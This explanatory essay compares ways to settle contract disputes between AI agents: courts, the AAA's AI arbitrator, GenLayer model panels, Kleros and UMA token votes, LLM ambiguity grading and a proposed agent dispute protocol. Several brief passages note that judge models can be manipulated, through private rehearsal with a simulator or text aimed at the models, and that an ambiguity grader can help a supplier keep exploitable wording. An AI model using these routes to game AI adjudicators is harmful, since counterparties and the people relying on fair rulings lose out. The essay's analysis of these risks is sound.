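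An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to obey. Under American federal law, a court will turn an arbitrator's award into a judgment, and will set it aside only on narrow grounds such as corruption or acting beyond the powers the parties gave. Misreading the contract is not one of those grounds, and in *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's interpretation stands even if it is a bad one. Most countries have also signed the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce foreign awards. The arbitrator therefore usually has the last word on what a term means.

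The parties can choose an arbitrator who knows the trade, as the grain merchants did. Speed and price depend on the procedure. According to a guide from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, arbitrators in 2024 earned 1,350 or 1,450 dollars for a commercial case and 1,750 for a construction case under the fast procedures of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). In cases under 25,000 dollars, the arbitrator decides from documents unless the parties arrange otherwise. Under the AAA's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025*, the claimant also pays an administrative fee that depends on the size of the claim. The arbitrator's fee alone exceeds the price of the customer records.

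### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In November 2025 the AAA began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that both sides agree to have decided on documents alone. The arbitrator's developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *International Arbitration* (2026).

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays 2,500 dollars, and the respondent has ten business days to agree and respond. The claimant then submits its evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises both cases, and the parties comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. After that, the parties can ask only to correct clerical,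 typographical or arithmetical errors. The rules provide no appeal on the merits, and a court can enter judgment on the award.

If both sides use all their time, these steps take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the comment stage. The AAA projects a total of 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for an ordinary small case on documents, so the parties would have to file early to meet that projection. Agents could do that easily, since they can assemble their logs in minutes. But the rules don't let either side demand documents from the other, so a buyer who suspects that the supplier's prompt mentions its reading of "duplicate" has no way to obtain the prompt.

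Few results were available in 2026. The American Arbitration Association's own page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*, claims cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster, but the law firm Akin attributes such figures to trials. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. Once a dispute has started, a party that gains from delay has little reason to agree. The February 2026 rules aren't limited to construction, but in mid-2026 the page still described the service as a tool for construction cases.

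The human signature makes the award easier to enforce. Akin warns that a court might refuse to recognise an award not made by a human arbitrator. A signature may not be enough if the human merely approves the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The parties in an AAA case see the AI's summaries but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

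In the customer-records sale, the fee determines whether a claim is worth filing. If the award makes the loser pay the 2,500 dollars, a buyer with 450 dollars at stake should file only if it is at least 85% sure of winning. But the fee is flat and covers all of a claimant's claims in the case, so a buyer with fifty disputed files from one supplier would pay 50 dollars per file. Fifty buyers with one file each could not share a case, because the service handles only two parties.

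The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision. The AAA announced in March 2026 that the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. The simulator could help a party settle a weak case early, but it also allows some of the private rehearsal that makes judge models easier to manipulate. The human reviewer is the main safeguard against such manipulation.

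### Panels of models

GenLayer is a blockchain whose contracts can contain ordinary sentences and consult language models. When a contract needs a judgment, such as whether a file meets "a reasonable standard", the network picks a small group of validators, which are computers whose operators have put up money to guarantee honest work. Each validator runs a model its operator has chosen. One proposes a result, and the others vote on whether their own results agree with it closely enough. A party that objects can post a bond and appeal to a larger group. Once the time for appeals has passed, the contract pays out the money it holds.

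This is fast and cheap, and no single company has to control the models. Its accuracy depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 15% of disputes wrong. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be wrong 2.7% of the time. The six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested on 119 contracts had an average correlation of 0.54 between their errors. With that correlation, a panel of five would be wrong about 13% of the time under a standard beta-binomial model, which assumes that some disputes are harder than others for every AI model.

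Under the same assumptions, a larger panel barely helps, since even a panel of hundreds would err in nearly 13% of disputes. An appeal from a few models to many therefore protects against a faulty or dishonest validator, but does little to correct a misreading that the models share.

### Votes by token holders

Kleros and UMA give the decision to people who own a particular crypto token. In Kleros, prospective jurors stake tokens in a "court" for a certain type of dispute. The software draws jurors at random, usually three, with better odds for those who stake more. They read the evidence and vote for one of a fixed list of outcomes. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and some of the tokens that the minority loses. A party can appeal by paying for a larger jury, which grows from three to seven and then to fifteen, so each appeal costs more than the last.

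UMA puts a question to a vote of all its token holders only as a last resort. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and if nobody challenges the answer within a short period, it stands. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, the first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote weighted by tokens, which can't be appealed. Voters who disagree with the majority lose some of their stake.

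Rewarding voters for agreeing with the majority is meant to make the truth the safest vote, because an honest voter expects others to see the same facts. When a word is unclear, the safest vote is the reading the voter expects others to choose. This favours the usual meaning and earlier rulings, which puts a party that bargained for something unusual at a disadvantage.

In all three blockchain schemes, a program holds the money and pays it out according to the result, so the winner doesn't need a court to collect it. But the program controls only that money, so it can return the buyer's 1,000 credits but cannot make the supplier clean the file or pay for any loss above the price. A party may also go to court and argue that the vote was not a valid arbitration. Votes can be combined with court enforcement, as in 2021, when a Mexican court enforced an award in a rental dispute in which a human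 arbitrator had adopted the outcome of a Kleros vote.

| Body | Cost of a first ruling | Time | Expertise | Main risk to independence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Filing fee, usually lawyers | Often months or years | Generalist judge, with expert witnesses | Low | Can seize assets and order disclosure |
| Human arbitrator | $1,350 to $1,750 under 2024 AAA fast procedures, plus a filing fee | 60 to 75 days on documents | Parties can choose someone from the trade | Arbitrators may want repeat business | Through a court |
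| AAA's AI arbitrator | $2,500 | 30 to 45 days (projected) | Trained on construction awards | Human may defer to the draft | Through a court |
| GenLayer | Small network fee | Minutes to hours | General-purpose models | Shared errors, text aimed at the models | Program pays out money it holds |
| Kleros | Jurors' fees | Days to weeks | Jurors choose their field | Reward for matching the majority | Program pays out money it holds |
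| UMA | Bond, which the winner gets back | Days | Any token holder | Large holders may have an interest | Program pays out money it holds |

### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In 2025, UMA voters had to decide what the ordinary word "suit" meant, with a great deal of money at stake. Polymarket had opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would be "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. According to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, "a consensus of credible reporting" would settle the question.

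In late June Zelensky wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit instead of his usual military-style clothes. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that dozens of media organisations, including the BBC, PBS and *The New York Times*, called the outfit a suit. The market first resolved to "Yes". Challengers objected that the outfit was not a traditional suit and that a market with the same question had resolved to "No" in May, although Zelensky wore a similar black outfit during that period. The question went to UMA's token holders, and the final result was "No".

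The reported sum at stake depends on the date of the report. Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* put it at 58 million dollars. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported more than 160 million shortly before the decision, and Struct lists 275 million from 8,800 traders. These are trading volumes, which count a share again each time someone resells it, so the ruling itself moved less money.

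Most of the objections were about who was voting. Protos reported that large UMA holders had disputed "Yes" twice and that critics accused them of manipulating the outcome. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quoted an anonymous user who called it the biggest scam in Polymarket's history. The allegation is hard to test because a token holder can also bet on the market under another account. Concentrated voting power is easier to show. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reported that, in a market that March on whether Ukraine would accept an American minerals deal, one large holder cast many of the votes for "Yes" although no mutual agreement existed. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

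"Suit" may be vague or ambiguous, depending on whether the doubt was about how formal a jacket must be or about two separate senses of the word. The clause on credible reporting should have avoided both problems by replacing the question "is this a suit?" with "did the press agree that it was a suit?". But voters still had to decide which outlets counted and how many made a consensus. For an earlier market, open for a week from 28 February, Struct listed photographs and videos as the source. That market required the suit to be clearly visible, which left voters to judge the jacket. In both markets, naming a source to settle the meaning gave voters another phrase to interpret.

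The bettors were people, and they had no agreement with each other to carry out. Nobody would buy tokens to win one 450-credit dispute between two agents. But if 5,000 open sales on a platform contain the same clause, and one vote fixes its meaning for all of them, 2.25 million credits depend on that vote. Suppliers would then have a reason to buy tokens, and the buyers, each with only one sale at stake, might not notice. Agents also make it easier to spread token holdings across many accounts.

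Agents that sign a platform's standard terms are also like the bettors in that neither wrote the words. But a supplier, unlike a bettor, can deliver the worst file that would pass under the ruling it expects, as it could with a predictable judge model.

### Scoring the wording before anyone disputes it

Researchers at the newsletter Free Systems tested whether a model could spot unclear market rules in advance. For *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, they collected 10,000 sets of market rules from Polymarket and another betting site, Kalshi, along with records of disputes. They had GPT-4.1 score the rules from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten possible faults, such as failing to name a source or to identify a person or organisation precisely. They then trained a second program to identify disputed markets from these scores.

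Given one disputed market and one undisputed one, the program told them apart correctly about three times in four. Three faults predicted disputes best: a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or organisation counts, and no clear source for settling the bet. The grader was too lenient towards rules that relied on credible reporting, so the researchers changed its instructions, telling it to grade the weakest route by which the rules allowed a market to resolve.

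The worst-graded markets were 3.4 times as likely to end in dispute as the best-graded ones. If 1% of the best were disputed, more than 96% of the worst would still be undisputed, so a low grade is a reason to look again but doesn't mean a dispute is likely. The scores may also be inflated, because GPT-4.1's training data might have included famous disputes such as the one over the suit. The researchers plan to test markets that have not yet resolved. They also note that causation may run the other way, since events that are hard to call are probably hard to write rules for.

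Two agents could run such a check on their draft for almost nothing and define any terms it flags. But a dishonest supplier could use the same check to find the words that leave the most room for interpretation, and keep them.

### A proposed ladder of tribunals

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, a system built for agents. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI submitted it as an individual in April 2026. It has no official standing and lapses on 27 October 2026 unless he renews it.

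The draft starts from the point that a tamper-proof record of what an agent did does not prove that the agent did what its principal wanted. Under its proposal, code settles "cryptographic" disputes, such as a broken signature or an expired authorisation, and arbitrators settle "semantic" ones, such as unclear specifications or goods that pass every check but are still unfit for use. This is roughly the difference between disputes about what happened and disputes about meaning. The boundary is hard to draw, and the draft itself lists a claim that an agent exceeded its mandate as cryptographic in one place and semantic in another.

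Each principal signs an agreement to arbitrate when it deploys its agent. Agents can only flag a problem, and a principal (or someone it has authorised) must then file the dispute. The procedure depends on the tier.

| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to dispute | None | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Who decides | Nobody | Panel of AI arbitrators | Panel of humans |
| Filing fee | None | 10% of value, $1 to $100 | 10% of value, $50 to $1,000 |
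| Deadline for a ruling | None | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | None | 12 hours | 48 hours |

Disputes over more than 1,000 dollars move from the middle tier to the top one. The money stays in escrow until the case ends, and if the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets it back. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee. It goes to five arbitrators from a different part of the pool, whose ruling is final.

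The customer-records sale just fits the middle tier. The buyer pays 100 dollars to file and gets the fee back if it wins. If it loses a frivolous claim, it forfeits the fee and pays the arbitrators about 20 dollars. With 450 dollars at stake, filing is worthwhile if the buyer has at least a roughly 20% chance of winning, compared with 85% for the AAA's service. Low filing fees give small buyers a remedy, but they also raise the probability of a dispute in Posner's formula.

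Stone illustrates the middle tier with a 250-dollar hotel booking. A business asks its agent for a room in "Portland", and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The order contains no checks that a program could run. The arbitrator finds the specification unclear and returns 175 dollars to the buyer, leaving the seller 75. The buyer also loses half of its 25-dollar filing fee.

The draft gives no reason for the 70/30 split, but splitting can be useful where no reading is clearly right. In the customer-records sale, the strict standard costs the supplier 300 credits more than the loose one. If buyers contested every loose file and arbitrators refunded more than 300 credits each time, the supplier would do better to meet the strict standard, even though nobody had ruled that "reasonable" required it. But buyers could then contest good files too, in the hope of a discount.

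The tiers work less well if the agents have already put a disputed meaning into code. Under the draft, a sale can include a function that checks the delivery, and if every check passes, the dispute resolves automatically. A `count_duplicates` function that compares whole rows would pass the supplier's file. The buyer could still raise a semantic dispute by claiming that the file was unfit for its purpose, but the draft doesn't explain how that claim survives an automatic resolution.

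Stone justifies all this by claiming that about 40% of cases on Kleros are about an unclear specification rather than whether something happened. The figure would be valuable because nobody else seems to have measured how often disputes are about meaning. But the draft cites no study for it, and its only reference for Kleros is the project's home page. The acknowledgements credit the draft's "empirical base-rate floor" to a contributor called Archaeologist in a brainstorming session, alongside others called DarkMirror and IdeaMatrix. These may well be AI agents. Until someone publishes a count of cases, the 40% is best treated as a guess.

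The proposal is also weak on independence. In the first version, SwarmSync, Stone's own company, would choose the arbitrators, although a publicly verifiable random draw would assign them to cases. Appeals in the middle tier also appear to go from one AI panel to another, which exposes them to the shared errors that limit GenLayer.

### When an appeal is worth its price

An appeal to an interpreter with different weaknesses can correct more mistakes, but it costs more. Suppose a judge model that errs 15% of the time gives the first ruling on the customer records, and a human arbitrator who errs 5% of the time will hear an appeal for 300 credits. If a mistake costs 450 credits, lowering the chance of one by ten percentage points is worth 45 credits, so for one sale the appeal costs nearly seven times what it gains.

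If the ruling also governs other sales with the same clause, the appeal gains 45 credits on each, so at least seven sales must share the clause to cover the appeal's 300-credit cost. If a mistake costs only the 150 credits that the two agents lose together, the gain is 15 credits per sale and it takes twenty sales to break even.

But the loser decides whether to appeal, and it benefits from any reversal, right or wrong. If the model's and the arbitrator's errors are independent, the arbitrator corrects a wrong ruling in 14.25% of cases and overturns a right one in 4.25%. An appeal is therefore worth about 83 credits per sale to the loser, which exceeds the fee when at least four sales are at stake. With four, five or six sales, the loser will appeal even though the gain in accuracy is worth less than the fee.

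It helps to know which rulings are doubtful. Suppose the judge model answers several wordings of the question, and its answers conflict in a fifth of disputes. In those disputes the model is wrong 45% of the time and the arbitrator 15%. In the rest, the model is wrong 7.5% of the time and the arbitrator 2.5%. The average error rates are still 15% and 5%, but appealing a doubtful ruling now gains 135 credits and pays off from three sales, while appealing any other ruling gains 22.5 credits and pays off only from fourteen. A contract could therefore send doubtful rulings to a person automatically and charge extra for appeals against the others.

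No realistic appeal fee works for very small contracts. If an agent buys data for 10 credits and a mistake costs 4.5, a 300-credit appeal is worthwhile only if it covers 667 sales with the same clause, so in practice the first ruling is final. The bottom tier of Stone's scheme has no rulings, and a buyer that dislikes how a seller reads "duplicate" can only stop buying. The wording and the choice of the first interpreter therefore matter most in small contracts, where nobody can afford to correct either.

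### Rulings that cover other contracts

The calculation for seven deals assumes that one ruling settles the others. A court's published ruling can do that, since later courts follow it or have to explain why not, and firms that never went to court can rely on it for free. Arbitration awards usually don't, because the AAA's rules keep cases confidential and an award normally binds only its parties. In arbitration, a buyer with seven sales from one supplier would need a contract stating that a ruling on one applies to all, or would have to bring all seven claims together.

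Stone's draft includes a store of past rulings, which later arbitrators would have to follow or distinguish from the case before them. It indexes rulings by a hash of the order's template, and two templates that differ by one comma have different hashes, so an arbitrator searching by hash could miss a ruling on the same phrase. Each ruling contains only a hash of the arbitrator's reasons, so someone would also have to publish the full text of the reasons. Stone leaves the tools for searching the store to a later version.

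Precedent can also repeat a mistake across many cases. A hundred arbitrators deciding a hundred sales separately would make different errors, but if they all followed one mistaken precedent, every decision would be wrong. A precedent can also come from a case where little was at stake. The May market on Zelensky's suit had a volume of about 2 million dollars, according to Struct, and challengers used its result to argue for "No" in a market more than a hundred times as large.

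Unequal numbers of contracts make this worse. Suppose a supplier sells on standard terms to many buyers, each of whom buys once. The supplier appeals every ruling it loses, because the result affects all its sales, and no buyer appeals. If each side's reading is correct half the time, and the model errs in 15% of its rulings and the arbitrator in 5%, then 9.6% of disputes are wrongly decided against a buyer and 0.4% against the supplier. Both tribunals are impartial, but their errors no longer balance out as Schwartz and Scott's argument for text requires. Buyers could correct this by sharing the cost of appeals, perhaps through a trade body, although each would prefer to let the others pay.

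Once a ruling shows how interpreters read "duplicate", either side can propose a different definition in its next contract for a fraction of a credit, which is cheaper than an appeal. An appeal is therefore justified only for sales already signed and for long contracts whose terms the other side won't reopen.
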